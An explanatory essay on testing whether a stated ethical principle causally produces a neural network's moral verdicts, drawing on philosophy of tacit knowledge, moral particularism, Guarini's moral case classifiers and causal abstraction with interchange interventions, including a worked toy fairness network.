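# Testing whether a stated ethical principle drives a model's verdicts: causal abstraction and interchange interventions

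## The difference between a rule that fits a model's verdicts and a rule that produces them

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers, whose values come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. People ask them for moral verdicts, the companies that build them publish ethical principles for the answers to follow, and the models will state a principle when asked. Researchers now have two tools for testing whether a stated principle plays any part in producing a verdict. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal description is true of a complicated system. An interchange intervention is an experiment in which a researcher copies part of a network's internal state from one case into another and checks whether the verdict changes as the principle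 predicts. Both belong to interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks.

The question arises because a principle can match every verdict a network gives without playing any part in producing them. Take two small networks that judge whether help has gone fairly to two people, Ann and Ben. Each network receives four yes-or-no facts: whether Ann is in need, whether Ben is in need, whether Ann gets help, whether Ben gets help. Each answers "fair" or "unfair", and the answers of both fit this rule: treat people alike when their needs are alike, and differently when their needs differ. (It is a crude rule. It passes the case in which only Ann is in need and only Ben gets help.)

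One of them, the comparing network, computes whether the needs match and whether the treatment matches, then answers "fair" when the two results agree. The other, the lookup network, maps the four facts directly to a verdict, like a table with sixteen rows. It also computes whether the needs match, but no later step uses the result.

The two networks give the same verdict in all sixteen possible cases, so their verdicts alone can't tell them apart. But the rule describes how the comparing network works, and only what the lookup network outputs. The networks are a moral interpretation of two circuits in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). The paper uses the circuits to raise a further difficulty, which is that a sufficiently elaborate redescription turns the lookup circuit into the comparing one. The formal definition of implementing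 a rule has to settle which redescriptions to allow.

The difference matters for real networks because there are always more cases to test. Two networks can agree on a thousand test cases and disagree on the next, and people usually want a principle so they can predict verdicts on cases nobody has tried. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab reports that networks can answer every test item correctly and still fail to match the intended rule when researchers swap their internal values, a mismatch that ordinary testing had not revealed.

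### Fitting and guiding

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished rules that fit behavior from rules that guide it. A rule fits behavior if it describes it truly, whereas guiding is "a matter of cause and effect". Quine imagined two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one modeled on Latin and a streamlined modern one, which admit exactly the same strings of words as sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English by the Latinate grammar, boys at another learn it by the modern one, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of every boy, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native speakers, though neither guides them.

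For Quine, a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it. A chatbot can recite almost any principle in its training data, so its ability to state a rule is little evidence that the rule causes its verdicts. A rule might also affect what someone says even though they cannot state it. Noam Chomsky and his followers held this about grammar, and Quine was suspicious of the idea but did not rule it out. He asked what observable fact could show that a speaker implicitly has one set of rules in mind rather than another that agrees with it on every sentence. He thought asking the speaker would not help, because the question has no clear meaning until someone supplies a test for it.

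Gareth Evans proposed such a test in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). His example is a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to form a hundred sentences. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry; "F" means bald and "G" means happy. One theory of what a speaker of this language knows has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. Another has an axiom for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining them. The two theories assign the same hundred meanings.

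Evans proposed that the name-and-predicate theory is true of a speaker when a single internal state underlies her understanding of all ten sentences about John, another underlies the ten about Harry, and so on. If she loses the state for "a", John's name, perhaps after a stroke, she should lose all ten sentences about him together. A speaker with a separate state for each of the hundred sentences could lose one of the ten and keep the other nine. A speaker of the first kind should also understand "a is F" the first time she hears it, if she has already learned "a" and "F" from other sentences.

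Martin Davies (1987) generalized this into the mirror constraint, which Alexander Miller defends in a survey chapter, *Tacit Knowledge* (1997). It requires the causal structure inside the speaker to mirror the structure of derivations in the theory. If the theory derives ten results from one axiom, the speaker's ten corresponding judgements must have a single common cause. Davies also added revision as evidence. When a speaker changes her mind about what one element contributes, the other sentences she reinterprets as a result can distinguish even between two theories that both break sentences into parts but differ in what each axiom contributes.

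A tacit rule need not be a belief. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, describes Evans's view as one about dispositions, in which the right theory depends on the causal structure of the physical states behind them. Wright went on to criticise this account. Miller's chapter answers him with replies from Davies, but also argues that tacit knowledge of an axiom cannot be a genuine propositional attitude, meaning a state like believing or wanting. We can therefore ask whether a rule produces a network's verdicts without first settling whether networks believe anything.

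The same test applies directly to Ann and Ben. In the comparing network, one internal value, "the needs match", determines all sixteen verdicts, so flipping it flips all of them. In the lookup network, damaging one row of the table changes only one verdict.

### What makes an act wrong and what makes a network answer "wrong"

Moral philosophers have a separate dispute about principles that is easy to confuse with this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes it as a disagreement over whether morality is best understood in terms of principles, which generalists affirm and particularists deny. A generalist would say that a principle about keeping promises, or a single ultimate principle such as maximising happiness, explains why a particular broken promise was wrong. A particularist such as Jonathan Dancy would say that the facts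 of the case made it wrong, that a feature that counts against one act may count differently in another, and that a principle is at best a summary of verdicts that don't depend on it.

The dispute between generalists and particularists such as Dancy is about moral facts, which is a separate matter from what causes a network's verdicts. Even if Dancy is right about morality, a company could train a network in which every verdict runs through one internal estimate of harm. A principle would then produce that network's verdicts, however badly it explained why anything is wrong. And if some form of utilitarianism is true, a network could still reproduce the utilitarian answer on every case from memorised examples. Evidence about whether a network runs on a principle therefore supports neither side of the dispute.

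When critics asked Dancy how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, he suggested that neural networks might show how. His suggestion is a causal claim about learners, so experiments could test it.

### Guarini's networks

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, first tested Dancy's suggestion in 2006, in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*. His later paper, *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), splits the suggestion into two claims: that a network can generalise from the cases it has learned to new ones, and that it can do so without general principles of any kind. According to Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, Guarini trained the network in the 2006 experiment on 22 short cases about two people, Jack and Jill. "Jack kills Jill; innocent lives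 are saved" was permissible, while "Jack kills Jill; Jack makes lots of money" was not. Guarini usually included a version of each case with the roles swapped, so there was also one in which Jill kills Jack and innocent lives are saved. He then ran 38 further cases, and the network was, in Wallach's words, "relatively good" at sorting them.

The network was also sensitive to its training cases, and could become biased towards the man or the woman if those cases did not give Jack and Jill the same acts. If a network's verdict depends on the killer's sex, it is not using a principle that ignores sex, but a lack of bias does not show what principle, if any, the network is using.

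The result modestly supports Dancy's claim about generalising but neither supports nor undermines the claim about principles. Nobody gave the network a principle, but training adjusts a network until its outputs are right, and it may get them right by computing something that amounts to "killing counts against, saving the innocent counts in favour". Wallach adds that the network could neither derive a principle nor give a rationale for its classifications. On Quine's strict condition, this means that no rule guides the network, because a system must be able to state a rule to be guided by it. Evans and Davies require only a common cause, which can exist in a network that can't state the rule, so by their standard Wallach's point doesn't rule out a guiding rule.

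Trivially, some rule always fits a network's answers, since a finite list of those answers is a rule of a kind. Guarini dealt with this in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* by asking about surveyable standards, which are limited in length and complexity. Any test of this sort needs such a limit, because without it the hypothesis that a rule is at work could not fail.

### Layers, hidden states and directions

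Guarini's later network, the Moral Case Classifier, is small enough to show what a network contains. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and 1 output unit. A unit holds a number, and a layer is a group of units that the network computes in the same step. A case enters phrase by phrase ("Jill", "kills", "Jack", "in self defense"), with each phrase represented by a fixed list of numbers. Every hidden unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its own weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Another 24 units keep a copy of the hidden layer from the previous phrase and feed it back, so by the last phrase the hidden layer reflects the whole case. The output unit then combines the 24 hidden numbers into a verdict, with 1 as the target for permissible and −1 for impermissible.

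The hidden state is the list of 24 numbers between the case and the verdict. Language models have much larger hidden states, typically thousands of numbers at each of dozens of layers for each position in the text.

A list of 24 numbers is also a point in a 24-dimensional space, and a direction in that space specifies a weighted sum of the numbers. For an example with two numbers, let the hidden state be h = (3, 1) and the direction be d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The dot product h·d = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 is how far the state lies along the direction.

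Researchers care about directions because training doesn't tend to confine each concept to one unit. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that had learned the task behind the Ann-and-Ben example, judging whether two pairs of objects are alike in that both pairs match or both differ. Treating groups of the network's units as the intermediate steps of the comparison did not work, but rotating the hidden layer, which means choosing new directions to measure it along, was enough to find those steps.

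In a companion paper to the one on case classification, Guarini trained the Moral Case Classifier on 59 cases, tested it on 267 more, and then examined the hidden states for all 326. Along the direction in which the states varied most, the permissible cases fell on one side of zero and the impermissible ones on the other. The network classified as impermissible one example of killing to free oneself from an imposed burden, as it had been trained to do with such cases. Oddly, the hidden state for that example lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, on a statistical measure of distance that accounts for each cluster's shape.

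Guarini's explanation is that two considerations are at work and pull against each other. Killing counts towards impermissibility and freedom from the burden counts towards permissibility; the weights leading into the hidden layer let freedom win, and the weights leading out of it let killing win. On a rival, holistic reading, killing-to-be-free is one indivisible feature with no separate parts to weigh. Guarini brings several observations against the rival:

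- The bare case "Jack kills Jill" comes out impermissible, although no case that bare was in the training set.
- With a meaningless placeholder instead of the verb, and freedom from a burden as the consequence, the verdict is permissible.
- The numbers of cases do not favour either side. The training set had 4 cases that combined killing with freedom from a burden and 4 that combined allowing to die with it, and the test set had 33 of each.

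This is a decent argument, which Guarini offers as an abduction, an inference to the best available explanation. But it rests on changes to the input and on positions in the hidden space, and his own finding shows that a state's position doesn't establish what the rest of the network does with it. The hidden state lay among the permissible cases, but the verdict was "impermissible".

### Reading a hidden state and changing it

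Probing is a systematic way to read hidden states. A researcher collects the hidden states for many cases, labels each with some property of the case, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the state. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the hidden states carry information about the property, but the network may not use that information to reach its verdicts.

The two networks for Ann and Ben show why a probe cannot establish that a verdict depends on a value. A probe for "the needs match" would score perfectly on both networks, since each holds a value that tracks whether the needs match in all sixteen cases. The verdict depends on this value in the comparing network, but the value has no effect in the lookup network.

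Finding the difference requires an intervention. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that fixes its value from the values of other variables. To intervene on a variable is to replace its function with a chosen constant, leave every other function unchanged and rerun the computation. Suppose Ann and Ben are both in need and only Ben gets help. Their needs match, their treatment doesn't, and both networks output "unfair". If we set "the needs match" to false in each network, the comparing network's two comparisons are both false, so they agree and its verdict becomes "fair". The lookup network's verdict is still "unfair", and changing that value doesn't affect its verdict in any of the sixteen cases.

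A researcher can do the same along a direction. To give the state h a new value c along d, the researcher replaces h with h + (c − h·d)d, which changes the state only along d. In the two-number example, setting the reading along d to 0 moves the state from (3, 1) to (1.44, −1.08). The later layers then run on the altered state, and the researcher looks at the verdict.

Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for a state to represent a property in a given task. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. Probing addresses only the first condition. The intervention on the comparing network addresses the other two. When "the needs match" is set to false, the network has a mistaken value for Ann and Ben, and its verdict is wrong in the way we would expect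 from that mistake.

Language models, like toy circuits, can carry information they don't use. A model's hidden state at the end of a moral case has to help predict whatever text might come next, so it may encode the passage's tone, its length and the ages of the people in it, whether or not the verdict depends on any of these. A probe for "somebody was harmed" might also succeed by detecting violent vocabulary. And because a probe is itself a trained classifier, a powerful enough one can work out a property that the network never computed. The Stanford AI Lab treats probes more modestly, as a guide to where an intervention is worth trying, because the number of possible places is astronomically large.

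An intervention supports a principle only if the verdict changes in the cases where the principle implies a change, becomes the verdict the principle implies, and stays the same in all other cases. A changed verdict alone is not enough, because overwriting a hidden state with random numbers will also change many verdicts, which shows only that the verdicts depend on that state in some way. Testing a principle therefore requires predictions about the steps between the case and the verdict, and no such predictions can be derived from a sentence such as "treat like cases alike" until someone writes out its steps.

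## Writing an ethical principle as a causal model

To write a causal model of the principle "an act is wrong if it breaks a promise with no grave excuse, or if it steals," a researcher has to decide which facts about a case matter, which values each fact can take, and what steps lead from those facts to a verdict.

Three facts matter here, and each becomes an input variable with the value 1 for yes or 0 for no:

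- P: the agent breaks a promise.
- H: keeping the promise would do grave harm.
- T: the agent steals.

The principle also combines two of these facts into the idea of a promise broken with no grave excuse. The intermediate variable D (undefeated breach) represents this combination, with D = P and not H. The verdict is W = D or T, where 1 means "wrong" and 0 means "permissible".

In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, a causal model is a pair (V, F) of variables and functions, and here V is {P, H, T, D, W}. The functions for P, H and T have no arguments and simply return whatever value the case supplies. As long as no variable depends on itself through a loop, anyone can run the model forward by filling in the inputs, then computing D, then W. The principle covers eight kinds of case:

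| What the agent does | P | H | T | D | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a harmless promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps a harmless promise and steals | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps a promise, doing grave harm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps a promise, doing grave harm, and steals | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Breaks a promise with no grave excuse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Breaks a promise with no grave excuse and steals | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
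| Breaks a promise to avoid grave harm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks a promise to avoid grave harm and steals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Filling in the table requires some decisions that the sentence leaves open. The sentence gives two conditions under which an act is wrong and doesn't cover any other act. A causal model must return a verdict in every row, so "if" has to become "if and only if". H concerns a promise, so every test case must include one, whether or not the agent keeps it. "Grave" needs a cut-off because harm comes in degrees and H has only two values.

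In the third row, the agent does grave harm by keeping a promise, and the verdict is "permissible" because the table records what this principle implies. Many people would call that act wrong, and they may well be right, but a network that answers "wrong" in this row is departing from the principle.

### What the intermediate variable adds

A causal model could leave out D and compute the verdict directly as W = (P and not H) or T, and all eight verdicts would be the same. But apart from the verdict itself, the only variables left to intervene on would be the inputs. Setting an input only moves the case to another row of the table, which a researcher can do by writing a different story and asking for a verdict. The causal model without D therefore does not specify how the network gets from the story to the verdict.

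Including D adds predictions that can't be tested with stories alone. If an agent keeps a harmless promise and steals nothing, setting D to 1 changes the verdict to "wrong", although nobody broke a promise. If an agent breaks a promise without an excuse and steals nothing, setting D to 0 changes the verdict to "permissible". Flipping D flips the verdict in all four rows without a theft and has no effect in the four rows with one. If nothing inside the network behaves this way, the principle matches the network's verdicts but doesn't describe how it reaches them.

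D is also a substantive choice, since other intermediate variables produce the same table. For example, let E be "the agent breaks a promise or steals", let G be "there is no grave excuse, or there is a theft", and let the verdict be "wrong" when E and G both hold. This model gives the same eight verdicts. A network might compute the principle this way, even though nobody would state it like that.

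### Rival accounts with the same eight verdicts

A researcher who wants to test for D has to pick a site, meaning the part of the hidden state that should carry it. With so many sites to choose from, and so many ways of reading each one, it is easy to keep looking until something fits. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper, complains that the search over ways of linking hidden states to hypothesised variables is "essentially unconstrained", and argues that theory should supply explicit restrictions that an experiment could refute. Its theory is linguistics, but the advice carries over to ethics. Before testing, the researcher should write down what else could be true of the chosen site in a network that gives all eight verdicts correctly:

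- **The site carries no undefeated-breach variable.** The network might look its verdicts up from remembered cases, or go through E and G. It might also compute D at some other site, so a failure here would not refute the principle for the whole network.
- **The site carries only P.** It records that the agent broke a promise, and later layers check for an excuse and for theft.
- **The site carries only the finished verdict.** Earlier layers have already done all the work, and the site holds W.

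The table shows which cases can separate these accounts from the principle. P and D differ in two rows, the ones in which the agent breaks a promise to avoid grave harm. W and D differ in three rows, all of them thefts. If every test case were about promises alone, D and W would always have the same value, and no experiment on those cases could tell a breach variable from a verdict. The theft clause looks like an afterthought in the principle, but the test depends on it. (How badly each rival scores depends on which cases the researcher pairs up.)

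### Weighed reasons

Many philosophers would reject the principle's all-or-nothing form. W. D. Ross, for example, held that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, that justice and gratitude count too, and that the right act depends on how these considerations balance. This kind of view is easy to write as a causal model with a weighted sum and a threshold. The intermediate variable is S = P + 2T − H, and the verdict is "wrong" when S is at least 1. An unexcused breach scores 1 and is wrong. A breach to avoid grave harm scores 0 and is permissible. Theft scores 2 by itself and 1 when keeping the promise would do grave harm, so it is wrong either way. All eight verdicts match the table.

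The weighing account is therefore also a serious rival, because D and S represent different views of what an excuse does. In the model with D, the excuse cancels the breach and has no bearing on theft, whereas with S it counts against wrongness in general, and theft happens to weigh enough to be wrong anyway.

*Moral Principles* (Knoks) compares the weighing and hedged views of principles. Its main example is a person on the way to a promised dinner who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond. On the weighing view, the promise still counts in favour of going to dinner, but the child's need outweighs it. On the hedged view, the principle about promises has a built-in "unless" clause and doesn't apply when a child is drowning. Knoks builds a formal model of each view and proves that every weighed model has a hedged counterpart that agrees with it on what the person ought to do, what counts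 as a reason, and which reason defeats which. Every hedged model also has such a weighed counterpart, provided its hedges only settle conflicts between rules.

Knoks's proof concerns what follows from a set of rules, so it leaves open which intermediate values a network computes. But it does mean that researchers often can't tell from verdicts whether a network weighs or hedges. A researcher could separate the two in the promise example by adding another consideration. Suppose deceiving someone adds 1 to S, and take cases in which keeping the promise would do grave harm. An agent who deceives someone and keeps the promise scores 0, which is permissible. An agent who deceives someone and breaks the promise scores 1, which is wrong. The outweighed promise still has enough force to change the verdict. In the model with D, keeping or breaking the promise never affects the verdict once there is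 a grave excuse.

Some excuses do seem to cancel a reason. Knoks suggests that if someone gets a promise from you by threatening force, you have no reason to keep it, and that it would be strange to say you have a reason that is outweighed. He handles such cases with a mixed view, in which principles have weights and can also have hedges. The corresponding causal model needs a new input, F, for a forced promise, and a sum that includes P only when F is 0.

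### Hedges and "other things equal"

People often state moral principles with an escape clause, as in "breaking a promise is wrong, other things equal". Nobody can test a principle in this form. Suppose a researcher writes it as D = P and not X, where X means "something prevents the breach from counting", but gives no function that determines X from the facts of the case. Whenever the network calls a broken promise permissible, the researcher can decide that X must have been 1, so the principle is compatible with any set of verdicts.

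Väyrynen, in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* (2009), makes the same complaint about such clauses in moral theory. Everyone already knew that lying gives a reason against an act unless something stops it from doing so, and the clause doesn't help anyone recognise or explain the exceptions. The philosopher Richard Holton has proposed a clause with more content, on which an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", where "that's it" means that no other moral principle, given the facts, supersedes this one. A researcher can compute whether this condition holds in a model with three inputs, but for real stories would first need a complete list of the other principles.

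One way to spell out the escape clause is to list the exceptions, as in D = P and not H and not F, with further terms as needed. Any finite list can be written as a causal model, though each yes-or-no input doubles the number of rows, so ten inputs give 1,024. Väyrynen doubts that a complete list would be short enough to grasp, and notes that a partial list may be a poor guide to new cases. He also objects that a bare list doesn't explain why it includes those conditions and not others.

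His alternative is to hedge a principle by what he calls its normative basis, the factor that makes a feature a reason. He compares two toy theories about lying. On one, a lie counts against an act because it undermines a beneficial practice, such as trusting what people tell us. On the other, it counts against the act because the listener is owed the truth. Both can excuse lies told in Diplomacy, a board game that is only fun if the players deceive each other. The first excuses them because they don't harm trust outside the game, and the second because the players agreed to play. But if the players all consented and the lies still damage their trust in one another afterwards, only the first theory implies a reason against the lies.

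Väyrynen's general schema is that any act with feature G has moral property M, provided that the basis of G's contribution to M is present. He says explicitly that the schema yields no verdicts until someone specifies the basis, so it becomes a causal model only at that point. For promises, B could be "breaking the promise would violate the other person's rights". The model would then use a function to compute B from the facts of the case and set D = P and B.

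The basis also affects the structure of the model. Two causal models can give identical verdicts for the two excuses so far, grave harm and a forced promise. In one, each excuse separately blocks the breach's effect on the verdict. In the other, both feed a single variable, "excused", which then blocks it. Väyrynen argues that a common factor unifies the exceptions to a moral principle and explains them. His argument doesn't settle whether a network has a common variable for its excuses, but an intervention could.

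A principle may also need more variables than its wording suggests. Väyrynen considers the possibility that there are two kinds of promise. One is binding because it is irrational to abandon a voluntary commitment for no good reason, the other because the person who received the promise has a right to have it kept. He says "promises ought to be kept" would then express two principles, each with its own basis. A network could likewise represent the two kinds of breach separately, and a researcher who looked for one variable covering both might find nothing.

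### Holism and the particularist's objection

Holism about reasons is Dancy's view that a feature may count differently from one act to the next, or not at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates it first with belief. Normally, if something looks red to you, that is a reason to believe it is red. But if you think you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if the point is to protest against a law that interferes in private life.

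Causal models can represent this holism, since a function can combine its inputs in any way. D is already holistic, because breaking the promise changes D when there is no grave excuse and makes no difference when there is one. A reversal needs only a slightly more complex function. Let I be 1 if the act is illegal and J be 1 if the law should not exist, with each 0 otherwise. The contribution of I to wrongness can then be I × (1 − 2J), which is +1 for breaking a proper law and −1 for breaking an improper one. Holism does rule out the simplest weighing models, which add up inputs with fixed weights, because in those models illegality would always change the total in the same direction.

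This is close to the standard generalist reply to holism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the wider debate attributes to several authors. Even if reasons depend on context, the dependence may follow a pattern that someone can write down, including which facts defeat a reason, which enable it and which strengthen or weaken it. Selim Berker thinks particularists are committed to the stronger claim that no finite expression describes how reasons combine into an overall verdict. If that claim is true, nobody could write down how they combine.

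A trained network must be codifiable in that sense, because it is a finite computation and so is itself a complete causal model of its verdicts. But its billions of weights are not a surveyable standard of the kind Guarini asked about. Philosophers on both sides of the moral debate similarly hold that an enormous generalisation listing every combination of natural facts with its moral status may be true, but would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing.

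Particularists also object that spelling a principle out changes it. The reason to act might start as "I promised". Someone points out that promises to do immoral things don't count, so the reason becomes "I promised, and the act isn't immoral". Then someone mentions duress, and the reason gains another condition. *Moral Particularism* argues that the final product is no longer a reason, but something more like a guarantee that it contains one. The promise counts in favour of acting, whereas the absence of duress only enables the promise to do so.

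Some generalists accept that the long sentence is the real reason and that "I promised" was always shorthand for it. But such a complex reason may seldom recur in other cases. Väyrynen's hedged principles avoid this problem by keeping the promise as the reason and treating the basis as a condition on it. Particularists also say that any principles compatible with holism would be true only by "cosmic accident". Generalists reply that this depends on what moral properties are, which doesn't follow from holism.

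The objection is right that the promise model leaves something out. In D = P and not H, the breach and the absence of an excuse are both inputs to an "and", and nothing marks one of them as the reason. This makes no difference to predicting yes-or-no verdicts, but it might matter if the stated principle is supposed to capture why the network answers "wrong". In that case, a finer model can help. Let P be 0 for a kept promise, 1 for a broken casual promise and 2 for a broken solemn one. Let D equal P when there is no grave excuse and 0 when there is. D now varies with the seriousness of the broken promise, while the excuse only switches D on or off, so the reason and the enabling condition have different effects that a researcher could look for. This seems to me a fair answer to the particularist, though it works only for principles whose reasons come in degrees.

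### Who labels the cases

The causal model takes 0s and 1s as input, but the network takes a story, so someone has to decide which values each story has. The simplest approach is to choose the values first and write a story to fit them. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started from 680 dilemmas that each challenge a moral rule such as "do not kill". They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rewrite each dilemma in up to three ways: stating the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the suffering more vividly, or making the person affected a relative instead of a stranger. The available actions and core outcomes had to stay the same. They left out variations that made no sense, reviewed the rest by hand, and ended with 302 dilemmas, of which only 108 had all three variations. Similar losses are likely when writing stories for the eight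 rows of the promise table, because some combinations are hard to turn into a natural story.

Their results also show how a label can be wrong even when the story is written correctly. Most of the shifts they measured across 22 networks made the rule-breaking action 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. Suppose vivid wording had that effect on the promise cases. The values assigned to P, H and T would stay the same, so the causal model would predict the same verdict. Perhaps the principle lacks an input that the network uses, or perhaps the vivid wording makes the network treat the same harm as grave when it otherwise would not. We can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

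The verdict also needs a labelling rule, since a network may give different answers to the same question. Sauter and Schirmer put each scenario to a network 60 times, using three question formats and two orders of the options, with ten repetitions of each combination. They counted a decision as reversed when the share of rule-breaking answers crossed one half.

The causal model computes W from the labels for P, H and T, and the researcher compares W with the network's answer, so the test doesn't need human moral verdicts. Using people's verdicts instead of W would confuse following the principle with agreeing with people. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 scenarios, and the best of the six networks listed in their comparison matched the human panel on 65 per cent of the scenarios. A network could score badly on that measure and still follow the promise principle exactly.

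People have to agree on the inputs, and H is the hardest to agree on. Replacing "grave harm" with a neutral description may not help much. Väyrynen notes that people can argue over plain descriptive terms, such as "vehicle" in the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park, and easily agree on some openly moral ones.

Suppose the labellers and the network classify one excuse in ten differently as grave or not grave. H affects the verdict only when the agent breaks a promise and steals nothing, so the causal model mispredicts a tenth of those cases and no others. That is only 2.5 per cent of verdicts if all eight rows are equally common, but the errors fall on the cases that separate D from P. When the labellers classify an excuse as grave and the network doesn't, the network treats the breach as undefeated, and a site that carries D looks as if it carries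 only P.

A researcher can reduce this problem by having several people label H independently and dropping any cases they disagree on. Sauter and Schirmer did something similar with verdicts, classing a scenario as ambiguous when between 40 and 60 per cent of their respondents chose to break the rule. Dropping the disputed cases makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the borderline excuses, so passing the test doesn't show that a network follows the principle in those cases.

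## When a network counts as implementing the rule

The promise model has five variables. A neural network is also a causal model, because each unit is a variable and the weights determine how its value depends on other units, but it may have millions of variables. Whether the network implements the principle therefore depends on what it takes for a small causal model to be true of a large one. Causation researchers studied this question for gases, elections and blood tests before anyone applied the answer to language models.

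Let ℒ be the low-level model, here the network, and let ℋ be the high-level model written from the principle. (The plain H in the promise model still means grave harm.) Run(ℋ) is the list of all the variables' values when the computation finishes. A hard intervention i fixes one or more variables at chosen constants, such as D at 1, and ℋ_i is ℋ after that change.

### Exact transformation

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, proposed a condition under which two causal models describe the same system. It uses two maps. The map τ takes complete states of ℒ to complete states of ℋ, and the map ω takes interventions on ℒ to interventions on ℋ. Their version uses probabilities. In the deterministic version that Geiger and colleagues use for networks, ℋ is an exact transformation of ℒ if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

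τ(Run(ℒ_i)) = Run(ℋ_ω(i)).

A researcher can intervene on the network ℒ, run it and translate the final state, or translate the intervention first and run the small model ℋ with it. Both procedures must give the same result. The map ω must also send at least one intervention on ℒ to each high-level intervention under consideration, so that every change considered in ℋ corresponds to a change that can be made in ℒ.

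Some natural-looking summaries fail this condition. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but experiments with different diets gave contradictory results. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the contradiction to total cholesterol being the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL count as the same intervention on the total but have opposite effects on the heart. A high-level model that includes only the total therefore can't predict both results.

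The same thing would happen in the promise example if a researcher replaced H and T with their sum, "the number of serious considerations besides the promise". Suppose an agent breaks a promise and the sum is 1. The verdict is "permissible" if the one consideration is grave harm avoided and "wrong" if it is theft.

The condition soon looked too weak. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, called its notion of an inessential difference "far too broad", for two reasons. With probabilistic models, a convenient choice of probabilities can hide a real difference between two systems. And because researchers choose ω separately from τ, they can also pair up interventions in ways that hide differences. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a high-level model that still counts as an exact transformation even though a causal link between two of its variables is missing.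 It also points out that the condition is easier to meet when fewer interventions are allowed. If researchers may intervene only on the inputs, the condition tests only the verdicts, and the lookup network for Ann and Ben would pass.

### Constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in several steps. In the later versions, τ determines ω, so ω is no longer a free choice. The strictest version is constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable stands for its own group of low-level variables. They expected this version to be the most useful in practice.

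They illustrate the grouping with an election. Ninety-nine people vote for or against a proposition after a campaign that may run one, both or neither of two advertisements. The high-level model replaces the voters with three groups of 33 and keeps only the number of votes in each group and who won. Voters within a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. Setting one voter's vote has no clear counterpart in this model because it doesn't determine the group's total.

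In a network, each high-level variable X corresponds to a group of units Π_X, and no unit belongs to two groups. A function π_X maps the joint values of those units to a value of X. Units that belong to no group are left out of the high-level description. Together, the functions π_X determine τ and ω, and ω covers only interventions that set whole groups, for the reason the voter example illustrates. If the equation for exact transformation holds with this τ and ω, ℋ is a constructive abstraction of ℒ.

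*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the definition to neural networks. In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended it to variables that a network represents across many units.

### The fairness rule in thirteen numbers

Geiger and colleagues give a network small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Read as the Ann-and-Ben case, the inputs are Ann's need, Ben's need, Ann's help and Ben's help, in that order. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by a matrix of weights and then replaces any negative result with 0. The row gives the unit that a weight comes from, and the column gives the unit it goes to:

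```
        W1                    W2               W3
  1  -1   0   0         1  -1   1   0         1
 -1   1   0   0         1  -1   1   0         1
  0   0   1  -1        -1   1   0   1        -0.99
  0   0  -1   1        -1   1   0   1        -0.99
```

An output of 0 means "fair" and anything above 0 means "unfair". The high-level model is the comparing rule, which the comparing network follows.

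The first two units of the first hidden layer form the group for "the needs match". They hold (0, 0) if the needs match, (1, 0) if only Ann is in need and (0, 1) if only Ben is. The other two units do the same for treatment. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the rule.

Suppose Ann and Ben are both in need and only Ben gets help. The table shows the normal run and a second run in which a researcher sets the first group to (1, 0), the state for "the needs differ".

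| | Normal run | First group set to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 1) |
| First hidden layer | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Second hidden layer | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Output | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's verdict | unfair | fair |
| Rule: do the needs match? | yes | no, by intervention |
| Rule: does the treatment match? | no | no |
| Rule's verdict | unfair | fair |

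In the second run, the output unit receives −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, which becomes 0. (The last two weights have to be negative, or the network would get every case wrong in which both needs and treatment differ.)

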